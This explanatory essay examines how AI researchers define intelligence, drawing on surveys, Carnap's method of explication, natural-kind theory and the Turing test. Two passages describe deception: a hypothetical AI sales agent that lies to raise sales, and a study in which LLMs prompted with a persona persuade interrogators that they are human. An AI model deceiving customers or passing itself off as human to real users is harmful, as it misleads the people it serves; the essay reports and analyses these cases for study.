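# Defining intelligence in AI research, and what the study of learning and behaviour can settle

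## What people disagree about when they disagree about intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed definition of "intelligence". Some mean that a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Psychologists who work with mental tests often mean whatever makes the same people do well on many different tests. Others mean success at reaching goals, or efficiency in learning something new. A machine can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so two people may agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

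John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, partly to set his project apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to a professor of computer science in Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), McCarthy later thought "machine intelligence" was a better choice, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing", and Arthur Samuel worried that "artificial" made the work sound phony. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term was marketing from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein-structure software, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and text generators.

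On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk made the same switch on their companies' next earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI". The order made no machine more capable. Most arguments about machine intelligence are harder to sort out, because people often make a claim about the word and a claim about the machine in the same sentence.

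### Four questions in one

A person who asks "Is AI really intelligent?" may be asking any of four questions. The first is about meaning, and concerns what the word means or what it ought to mean if scientists are to use it. The second is about ability, and concerns what a given system can do. The third is about likeness, and concerns whether the system does these things as humans do them. The fourth is about power, and concerns whether machines could come to have more control over events than people have.

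In AI research, an agent is a system that acts, its environment is the world it acts in, and its reward is a number that scores how well it does. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent, and the reward might be one for a win, a half for a draw and zero for a loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

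Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, human-level ability, but authors disagree about the threshold. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same essay cites a press report that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at about $100 billion in profits, which a company could approach by raising its prices without making its systems more capable.

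Nobody disputes that a pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person. It works differently from a schoolchild, who recalls times tables and carries digits, and it has no power over anyone. Whether it is intelligent depends only on what the word means, and the usual answer has changed. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that people once regarded memory and numerical computation, which still appear in some intelligence tests, as hallmarks of human intelligence. The writer at Tom's Guide now uses the calculator as the obvious example of something that beats people at arithmetic without being more intelligent than they are in any meaningful sense.

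A chess program does something that most people would call thinking if a human did it. It beats the best players in the world by examining vastly more positions than a grandmaster could, so it is very good at chess but not much like a human player. It can do nothing except play chess, so the question of how much power it has doesn't arise.

An octopus cannot add, play chess or sit a written test, but it can learn to open a jar to get at the crab inside, and it has more neurons in its arms than in its brain. There may be no answer to whether it is more intelligent than a chess program, even for a biologist who knew everything an octopus can do. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) cites the primatologist Frans de Waal for the idea that there can be different kinds of cognition that do not form a hierarchy.

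With an LLM all four questions are open at once. Even its abilities are in dispute, although some of the facts are not. A 23-year-old amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to attack a mathematical problem that had stood for 60 years, Erdős Problem #1196. The model supplied the main logical step and mathematicians verified it, as Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports. Yet three leading researchers, whom The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* sets side by side, judged the systems of 2026 quite differently:

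- Yann LeCun of AMI Labs says that current LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence shows when one solves new problems without prior training.
- Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks AGI possible within five years.
- Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still cannot learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs.

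LeCun and Vinyals disagree less than they seem to, since both think the models fall short when it comes to going beyond their training. Vinyals, however, admits that his own use of the word has changed, and that change is not a discovery about the models. There is also a disagreement about fact. An unsolved problem in mathematics is new by any ordinary standard, so LeCun's verdict depends on how much of the method was already in the model's training data, which researchers could investigate. The dispute over whether AGI has already arrived also mixes questions of meaning and fact. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it has arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that it has not, partly on the ground that those who say it has have redefined the term.

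Worry about the power of AI is older than the LLM. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in all intellectual activities. Such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't require the machine to think as humans do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the word to mean a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest.

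Not every definition of superintelligence involves power. Hector Zenil of King's College London told Nautilus that he takes the word to mean a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. A machine could meet that standard with no connection to the outside world.

### Some seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Half of the AI researchers' definitions contain the word "goal", compared with two of the psychologists' 35. The psychologists write more often of judgement, abstraction, learning and adjustment to circumstances.

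Some of the definitions conflict. For Arthur Jensen, intelligence is "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". Anne Anastasi calls it a composite of several functions and ties it to what a person needs for survival and advancement "within a particular culture". Part of this disagreement is factual, since researchers can check whether people who do well on one kind of mental test also do well on the others. But even if they do, Anastasi could accept the finding and still hold that the word "intelligence" should refer to the whole set of abilities rather than to the general factor.

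In 1923, Edwin Boring bluntly defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests," which can't be used to decide whether an octopus is intelligent. Notes from the Circus recounts that he admitted the definition was narrow, but thought it the only place from which a rigorous discussion of the tests could start.

Among AI researchers, Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems" and Roger Schank defined it as "getting better over time". A strong chess program whose code and settings never change meets Minsky's definition but not Schank's. A child in the first month of learning chess, who plays badly but is improving, meets Schank's but not Minsky's. The two men could agree on all the facts about the program and the child and still disagree about which is intelligent.

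Legg and Hutter see more agreement than this sample might suggest. They say that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing, and they identify three recurring features: an agent has intelligence as it interacts with an environment, intelligence relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They use these features to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition doesn't require learning or understanding separately, because these matter only as means to success.

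That is a reasonable way to tidy up the list, but it does not reconcile all the definitions. Schank equates intelligence with improvement, so by his definition an agent that was competent everywhere from the start and never improved would have no intelligence. The psychologist James Drever required that the animal or person be aware, however dimly, of the relevance of its behaviour to an objective. Legg and Hutter's definition does not require awareness. They concede that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, and recommend theirs as more concise, precise and general.

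People also disagree about whether intelligence is a quantity at all. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of "linearly increasing intelligence", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has ranked successive models as a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler. Notes from the Circus objects that such talk makes sense only if intelligence lies on a single scale where equal steps are equal amounts, and that nobody has justified that assumption. The objection has some force against anyone who says that a machine is "more intelligent than humans" without naming a measure, but much less against the claim that a machine outdoes humans at a long list of named tasks, because that claim is about ability and needs no common scale.

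### What researchers say they mean

Højer and her or his colleagues' survey is the best evidence on how working researchers use the word.

Højer and colleagues collected answers between November 2024 and January 2025 through academic mailing lists, social media and their own networks. They received 303 complete responses from people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science, linguistics and other fields. Most respondents worked at universities, and most lived in north-western Europe or North America. Another 86 people started the questionnaire but did not finish it, and many stopped just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence", though impatience would also explain why people stopped there.

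Respondents saw a list of criteria, each with a short working definition, and ticked those relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". They then ticked the criteria they thought current LLM-based systems lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in current LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
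| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Generalization here means handling new types of data and situations, adaptability means making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and reasoning means logical inference. Support for these three hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage. Respondents were more divided on whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent. Overall 29% agreed that they are, but about 56% of students agreed and about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. In a list of animals and machines, LLM-based chatbots ranked below ants and above amoebas by the share of respondents who called them intelligent.

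So people who largely share their criteria still reach different verdicts. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether these systems can generalize. But some of it may be about words, because the working definitions leave open how new a situation has to be. The column on what LLMs lack is also hard to interpret. Only 53% ticked embodiment, meaning a place in a physical environment, although a chatbot has no body. An unticked box could therefore mean "not sure" or "not relevant" as easily as "the system has this". The respondents were also judging models from early 2025 at the latest, so the 29% does not show what researchers think of the much stronger systems of late 2026.

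Only 16.2% of respondents said that one of their research goals was to create technology that would meet their own notion of intelligence. They were more likely than the rest to call LLMs intelligent. People who believe in this goal may be more likely to pursue it, or pursuing it may influence their judgement, but the survey data can't show which explanation is right. When asked about tests, 62% of respondents said that no adequate test of intelligence exists.

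### The disagreement in 2026

Even as machines have improved, people still disagree about whether their intelligence is fundamentally different from ours. In September 2026 the journalist Sara Talpos published interviews in the magazine Undark with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, reports in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (2026) that the experts mostly regard the two as fundamentally different. Bender, one of the five, locates the difference in how humans attach meaning to words. Downes suspects that the experts cannot explain how humans do this. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what brains and computers are made of. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking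 Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do and how researchers could better measure machine cognition.

Bender and Downes disagree mainly about whether a chatbot's processes are like a human's. They could watch the same chatbot answer a thousand questions, agree on every score, and still disagree about this. Downes has a point that anyone who claims the processes differ needs to explain how the human one works. But his own claim that they are the same needs that explanation too, since he cannot show that two processes match if nobody knows how one of them works.

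Evidence can do a great deal to settle disagreements about ability, because researchers can set a system a task and see what happens. It can also help with likeness, once somebody has said which similarities count. Questions about power are partly forecasts, and the answers depend on what people allow machines to do. Disagreements about meaning look hardest to settle, since no experiment on an octopus or an LLM seems able to show that Minsky's definition is right and Schank's is wrong. But *AI Is Evolving*, by the Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, holds that advances in AI are compelling people to rethink what intelligence truly is. If that is right, findings about machines can correct a definition as well as show which machines meet it. We still need to test whether they can, and how much evidence can settle about ability, likeness and power.

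## What a definition of intelligence can be right or wrong about

Whether any evidence could favour Minsky's definition over Schank's depends on what they were trying to do. They may have been describing how people use the word "intelligence", proposing a better concept for scientists to use, or trying to say what some real thing in nature consists of. Since "intelligent" is a compliment, they may instead have been expressing a view about which abilities deserve praise. A finding that refutes a definition with one of these aims may be irrelevant to a definition with another.

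### Reporting how people use the word

A definition that reports how people use a word is true or false, and evidence of how they use it settles which. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This is exact and easy to measure, but it is false as a report of usage because nobody uses the word that way.

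Højer and colleagues' survey of researchers is evidence of this sort. Most respondents ticked generalization, so a dictionary of researchers' usage that left it out would be wrong. But how people apply a word can differ from what they say it means. A researcher might tick "adaptability" and then refuse to call bacteria intelligent when a colleague points out how well they adapt. A good report of usage therefore has to fit both the definitions speakers give and the way they apply the word.

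Sometimes the evidence shows that a word has more than one meaning. As Chen recounts, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that some people used "probability" for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, others used it for how often something happens in the long run, and no broader concept covered both. The probability that the butler committed the murder can't be a long-run frequency, since the murder happened once. Scholars who attacked one another's definitions of probability were often defining different things, and some of the psychologists and AI researchers in Legg and Hutter's collection may also be defining different things.

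Experts' approval of a definition shows that they accept it, but not that the concept will be useful. Monett and Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions of intelligence. Chen reports that the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, which equates intelligence with adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources, did best, with 56% agreeing. Similarly, a poll of eighteenth-century sailors would have been good evidence of what "fish" meant but poor guidance for zoologists.

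### Replacing the word with a better one

Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle who later worked in the United States, thought that scientists often need to replace an everyday concept rather than describe it. He called this explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his account of the task from 1950: "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He judged the replacement by four criteria:

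- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap permits considerable differences.
- **Exactness:** the new concept has exact rules for its use, which connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** scientists can use it to state many general laws or, in logic, theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

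Carnap gave simplicity the lowest priority, as a way to choose between concepts that do about equally well on his other three criteria. All four criteria are matters of degree, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap.

Carnap's best-known example is "fish". In everyday use, the word once covered roughly every animal that lived in the sea, including whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists found that whales, unlike cod, have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young. Few anatomical generalizations hold for all sea animals, but many hold for the narrower group of cold-blooded animals with gills. So zoologists adopted a concept for that group, which Carnap called "piscis" to distinguish it from the old one.

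A sailor who called a whale a fish, meaning only that it was an animal living in the sea, was right. If he had added that whales have gills, he would have been wrong about whales, not about the word. The discovery that whales have lungs therefore did not prove his concept false. Zoologists learned that it was a poor concept for stating biological laws. They replaced it with one that was less similar to it but more fruitful, and they could not have known that the change was worthwhile without studying whale anatomy.

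Carnap concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. Several replacements for one everyday word can also exist side by side, as his own work on "confirmation" shows. In one sense, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above a threshold such as 0.9. In another sense, E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence comes in. If a blood test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.001 to 0.1, it confirms that hypothesis only in the second sense, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. Carl Hempel had shown that assumptions which each looked plausible together led to the absurd conclusion that every hypothesis confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia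 of Philosophy, Carnap traced the trouble to a confusion between these two senses.

Minsky's and Schank's definitions could be a similar pair. Minsky's is about how well an agent solves hard problems now, and Schank's is about how fast it is getting better. Both are worth measuring, and researchers don't have to reserve the word "intelligence" for only one of them.

Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear once stated precisely. Strawson's objection has force when people answer an old question with a new concept and don't say so. A parent who asks whether a chatbot is intelligent may want to know whether to trust it with a child's homework, and a company that replies with a score on its own measure has not answered that question.

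### Can evidence count against a definition?

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, defend their own definition by argument alone, on the ground that nobody can verify a definition empirically or formally. They think that researchers need an agreed definition before they can begin testing. With the missing steps filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

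1. An experiment can show that a system is intelligent only if the experimenters have already settled what counts as intelligence.
2. To settle what counts as intelligence is to adopt a definition.
3. So an experiment meant to test a definition must take for granted either that definition or a rival.
4. If it takes the same definition for granted, the test is circular. If it takes a rival for granted, it shows only that the two definitions differ.
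5. Therefore no experiment can verify a definition.

Suppose someone defines intelligence as adaptation, and a biologist shows that bacteria adapt very well. The person who gave the definition can accept that bacteria are intelligent. A critic who says they obviously aren't is relying on some other idea of intelligence, and the experiment provides no evidence for that idea.

The first premise is true, but it applies only to experiments whose result is a judgement about intelligence. Researchers can also measure how quickly rats learn a maze, whether the quick ones are better at finding hidden food, and whether the rats keep either skill in new surroundings, without calling any of this intelligence. Similarly, zoologists could observe that whales have lungs without first redefining "fish".

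Findings like these bear on a definition's fruitfulness, which is partly an empirical matter. Suppose two groups of researchers define intelligence differently and measure the same 200 agents. The first group's scores predict how the agents will do on new tasks, while the second group's predict only the results of repeating the same test. Nobody has refuted the second definition, but there is little reason to keep it. In a passage that Chen quotes, Carnap describes real cases in which psychologists defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, failed to find laws connecting it with anything else, and finally discarded it.

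Evidence alone can't settle which definition to use, because somebody has to decide which predictions matter. A school choosing pupils for extra lessons and a firm choosing software may want a measure of intelligence to predict different things. Chen points out that we can judge a concept's fruitfulness properly only later, by how many scientific theories come to use it.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia reject Turing's conversation test because of facts about machines. Turing assumed that a system skilled enough at conversation must be intelligent, and they think he did not foresee what machines could do with modern computing power and data. They have given up a test, not a definition. But if we can learn from experience that a test was badly designed, we can also learn that a definition built on that test is a bad one to work with.

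### Looking for a natural kind

A more ambitious reply is that a definition can be plainly wrong, because the word already refers to what philosophers call a natural kind, a grouping whose nature scientists can discover. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "natural kind" as an honorific that sets such groupings apart from arbitrary ones.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "water" and "gold" refer to whatever substance the samples people apply them to are, even before anyone knows its composition. People used "water" for the stuff in rivers and rain long before chemists discovered that it was H2O. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, and argued that this liquid would not be water. A definition of water as the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers would help people recognise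 it but would be wrong about what it is.

If "fish" had always meant whatever biological group cod and herring belong to, the sailor who called a whale a fish was mistaken after all. Carnap and Putnam could agree about everything the zoologists found and still disagree about whether those findings showed he was wrong or only gave scientists a reason to use the word differently than he did.

Putnam's account works only if the samples have something important in common. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals with different compositions, so chemists cannot discover a single nature that makes something jade. "Intelligence" may or may not be like "jade". If people, crows and octopuses solve problems through the same kind of process, that process is a candidate for what intelligence is, but if they use unrelated processes, there may be no single thing for scientists to find.

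Living things seldom share an essence as simple as water's, which is H2O. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind can instead be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. A three-legged tiger without stripes is still a tiger, but biologists can predict a good deal about an animal from knowing it is a tiger, because interbreeding and common descent keep tigers alike.

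Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, asks whether human intelligence is a cluster of this sort. The properties would be people's performances on the parts of an IQ test, along with the mental processes and perhaps the genes behind them. The mechanism would be the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation among people's scores on different mental tests. Members of a cluster need not share every property, so Boyd's account fits well with cases where two people have the same low IQ for different reasons, such as a metabolic disorder in one and a head injury in the other.

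The account does not work if g is only a summary of the scores. A correlation between scores doesn't show what causes it, and Serpico treats it as an open empirical question whether any mechanism corresponds to g. He cites psychologists who think that no single mental process explains it, and quotes others who compare general intelligence with health. There are no genes for health as such, and health has no location in the body, but a component of intelligence such as working memory may well depend on identifiable processes in the brain. If the sceptics are right, an IQ test measures a set of abilities with no common mechanism behind them. Serpico concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind in any sense.

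That conclusion is more modest than it may sound, because Serpico also says the findings about g are still under debate. The conclusion also concerns differences among people. If neuroscientists found a mechanism behind g, they would learn why some people do better than others on human tests, but not whether an octopus or an LLM belongs to the same kind.

The question has stayed open since, and Serpico's later encyclopedia entry, *Intelligence*, calls intelligence one of psychology's most influential yet contested constructs. Intelligence might still be a natural kind even if it doesn't meet Boyd's requirements, since Brigandt argues in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'* that each recent theory of natural kinds captures some of the kinds scientists use but not all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* suggests that fear and anger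 might be natural kinds because people recognise them across different cultures. That argument looks weaker for intelligence, at least if Anastasi was right to tie intelligence to what a person needs within a particular culture.

### Intelligence as a term of praise

Calling a system intelligent also praises it, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether it is intelligent because their values differ. Chen imagines an AI agent that achieves high sales through deception, unaware of the consequences or the ethics. He doubts that we can reasonably rate its intelligence highly. Someone else could call the agent very intelligent and also dishonest, and more sales figures would not resolve the disagreement.

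In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called a concept "essentially contested" if competent users go on disagreeing about it because it both describes and evaluates. Arguments about whether a country is a true democracy are often like this. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds several of Gallie's marks in "intelligence": it is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases can change how people apply it, and rival users know that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether the concept meets all of Gallie's conditions, including whether the rivals recognise a common exemplar. An ordinary adult human is an obvious candidate, since hardly anyone in these disputes denies that people are intelligent.

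Aguilera Briones predicts that evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute on its own. To demonstrate this, the paper uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under several families of definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests, learning new skills or a scale of capability levels. Under economic definitions, it remains undecided without evidence that the systems can replace workers.

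One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so other judges might reach different results. The demonstration shows only that the verdict depends on the definition, not that values explain why people choose the definitions they do. People argue about what "AGI" really means, though nobody argues about which of the two meanings of "bank" is the true one. A likely reason is that investment, regulation and prestige depend on who gets to use the term "AGI".

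Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li argue that values also enter into measurement, in both IQ tests and AI benchmarks. An IQ score is a weighted average of subtests, which Chen compares with the scoring of a decathlon. Somebody has to choose the subtests, including arithmetic but not emotional sensitivity, and decide how much each one counts. Benchmark designers make similar decisions when they include programming but not comforting a frightened child. Even keeping only the subtests that best predict success at school requires a value judgement, because the test-maker has to decide that success at school is the thing worth predicting.

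Once the tasks and their weights are fixed, a machine's score doesn't depend on what anyone values. Values affect which tasks people choose and whether they take the score as a measure of intelligence.

People can test how much of a dispute comes from using "intelligent" as praise by trying to continue it without the word. Suppose two people agree that the sales agent plans ahead, sells well and lies. If they have nothing left to argue about, they were arguing about a word. If they still disagree about whether anyone should admire or reward such a system, they disagree about values, and a better definition of intelligence won't help them.

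### Carnap's criteria at work

In 2019 Wang adapted Carnap's criteria to defining intelligence for AI research. He asks that a working definition stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Carnap asked for exactness rather than a sharp boundary, and a concept can have the first without the second. A temperature scale, for example, is exact but draws no sharp line between hot and cold. Carnap also thought that concepts which measure an amount are generally more fruitful than concepts which sort things into classes. If intelligence comes in degrees, researchers may do better with a good scale than with a boundary between the intelligent and everything else.

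Chen applies Carnap's four criteria to six definitions. He wants one that means the same thing whether we compare two people, two AI agents, or a person with an agent. His verdicts, in brief, are these:

| Intelligence is... | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a score on IQ tests | Weak: leaves out animals and infants | Generally good | High for people, doubtful for AI | Looks simple but isn't |
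| solving complex problems | Flawed: favours specialists and strong bodies | Poor: "complex" has no fixed meaning | Hard to test in very able systems | Excellent |
| maximizing reward | Weak: favours greed and short-sightedness | "Reward" differs between people and machines | People's and machines' rewards are hard to compare | Among the best |
| adapting to environments | Too broad: lets in bacteria and viruses | Can be high | Nobody can test every environment | Very good |
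| learning efficiently | Weak: children would outrank adults | "Learning" differs between people and machines | Easy to test, but may slow useful work | Poor |
| predicting accurately | Incomplete: lets in weather-forecasting systems | "Prediction" differs between people and machines | High | Excellent |

Chen rules out any definition that is seriously deficient on one of the criteria, then looks for the best balance without giving scores or weights. He considers prediction the most promising of the six, but thinks it leaves out whether one benefits from the prediction. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they predict equally well but only one stays dry. He therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

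For Chen, prediction includes both working out what an action would lead to and reacting quickly to a familiar pattern, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. The ability to benefit consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. The crow in the fable, which drops pebbles into a pitcher until it can reach the water, does all of this well.

As Chen accepts, the clause about benefit brings the definition closer to everyday usage and makes it less simple. He claims that it also improves exactness and fruitfulness, but neither claim is convincing. He argues that the new definition is more exact because it matches human prediction more closely, but a closer match is evidence of similarity, not exactness. "Benefit" is harder to define precisely than accuracy. Chen himself says that observers who disagree about whether licking a wound helps it heal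 will disagree about whether an animal that licks its wounds is behaving intelligently.

Benefit is also harder to test than accuracy. One of Chen's objections to defining intelligence as reward maximization is that a machine may play a puzzle game only for points while a person plays partly for fun, so their scores are not comparable. But he would test his own definition by giving people and AI agents the same simulated laundry, asking them when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, and measuring how wet the clothes are at the end. A person who doesn't care about laundry will do badly for the same reason as the person who plays for fun. Chen thinks experimenters can easily give all participants in a simulation the same goal. If they can, they can also do so in the puzzle game, and his objection no longer counts against reward maximization.

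So Chen's definition is better than plain prediction only if similarity to everyday usage outweighs the other criteria combined. Carnap did not give similarity that much weight, and he accepted a definition of fish that excludes whales. A researcher who cares most about testing could keep plain prediction as the definition and accept that a weather-forecasting system has a little intelligence.

Plain prediction is not the best definition under every weighting of the criteria either. On Chen's verdicts, a researcher who puts exactness first should prefer adaptation. A psychologist who puts fruitfulness first, and judges it by the regularities researchers have already found, should prefer IQ scores for work on people, because they correlate with school achievement.

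Chen's high rating of prediction also depends on his belief that systems which predict well in a test will predict well in similar situations outside it. He imagines a bank's lending program that is excellent on Japanese men aged 25 to 40 but little better than guessing on a 50-year-old American. He counts this against defining intelligence as problem-solving, although the program is failing at prediction.

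Chen's least reliable verdict is his criticism that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes unlimited data. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose version he discusses, measures how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, so a system that needs less data scores higher. Chen also objects that AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, so the definition would rank them far above people, contrary to the prevailing view. But memorizing many examples is different from learning a lot from a few. The prevailing view is also not a good enough reason to reject a definition, since the same reasoning would have required zoologists to keep classifying whales as fish.

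An experiment could help decide whether the clause about benefit is worth including in Chen's definition. Researchers could have people and AI agents run a simulated shop, and record how accurately each forecasts sales and how much profit each makes. The same participants could then run a simulated farm or hospital, to test how well the two measures predict success there. If forecast accuracy alone predicts success as well as accuracy and profit together, the clause complicates the definition without improving the prediction. If adding profit improves the prediction, Chen has a reason to prefer his definition that does not depend on how anyone uses the word "intelligence".

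## Intelligence judged by behaviour alone

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way to discuss machine intelligence without defining it first. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too unclear to be worth discussing. He asked instead whether a digital computer could do well at a game, now called the Turing test. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a human and a machine, and each player tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The interrogator can ask about anything from poetry to arithmetic, but can't find out how the players work.

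Turing's paper discusses intelligence less than its title suggests. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" occurs only once after the title. Later writers have therefore had to decide what passing Turing's test would show.

Some read the test as a definition of intelligence. The course text *24.09x Minds and Machines*, for instance, presents Turing as the author of an influential behaviourist definition, one that mentions only what a system does or would do. On this reading, an octopus is not intelligent because it cannot pass the test. Others read the test as a sufficient condition, so that whatever passes is intelligent, but something that fails, like the octopus, may be intelligent too. According to the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Turing was willing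 to settle for this. One can also treat a pass only as evidence that a system is intelligent, which other facts about the system can outweigh.

A single unintelligent machine that passed the test would refute the claims that passing defines intelligence and that passing is sufficient for it. Passing could still be evidence of intelligence, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive.

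Another objection, from Block, is that defining intelligence as nothing more than passing the test makes the test infallible by definition. Nobody could then sensibly ask whether a machine passed by luck, or whether a person failed only because she was half asleep.

### An experiment with GPT-4.5

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

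The AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA looks for key words and answers with stock phrases. In Block's example, someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", and the program asks what else comes to mind about the father. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check on the interrogators, whose failure to spot GPT-4.5 would mean little if they could not tell even ELIZA from a human.

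Every LLM received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator it was human, along with facts about the game and recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama also received instructions to adopt the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models.

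The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
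| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human. GPT-4.5 with the persona exceeded that standard, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than the real person. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Interrogators chose correctly 64% of the time overall against GPT-4.5 without the persona, so even that version met Turing's figure, about 25 years later than he predicted.

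The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing the model. If intelligence were the same thing as passing the test, telling GPT-4.5 to drop its full stops and hide its knowledge would have made it intelligent. A more natural explanation is that the model had the same abilities all along, but the basic prompt didn't lead it to use them in the right way. If so, failing the test is poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence.

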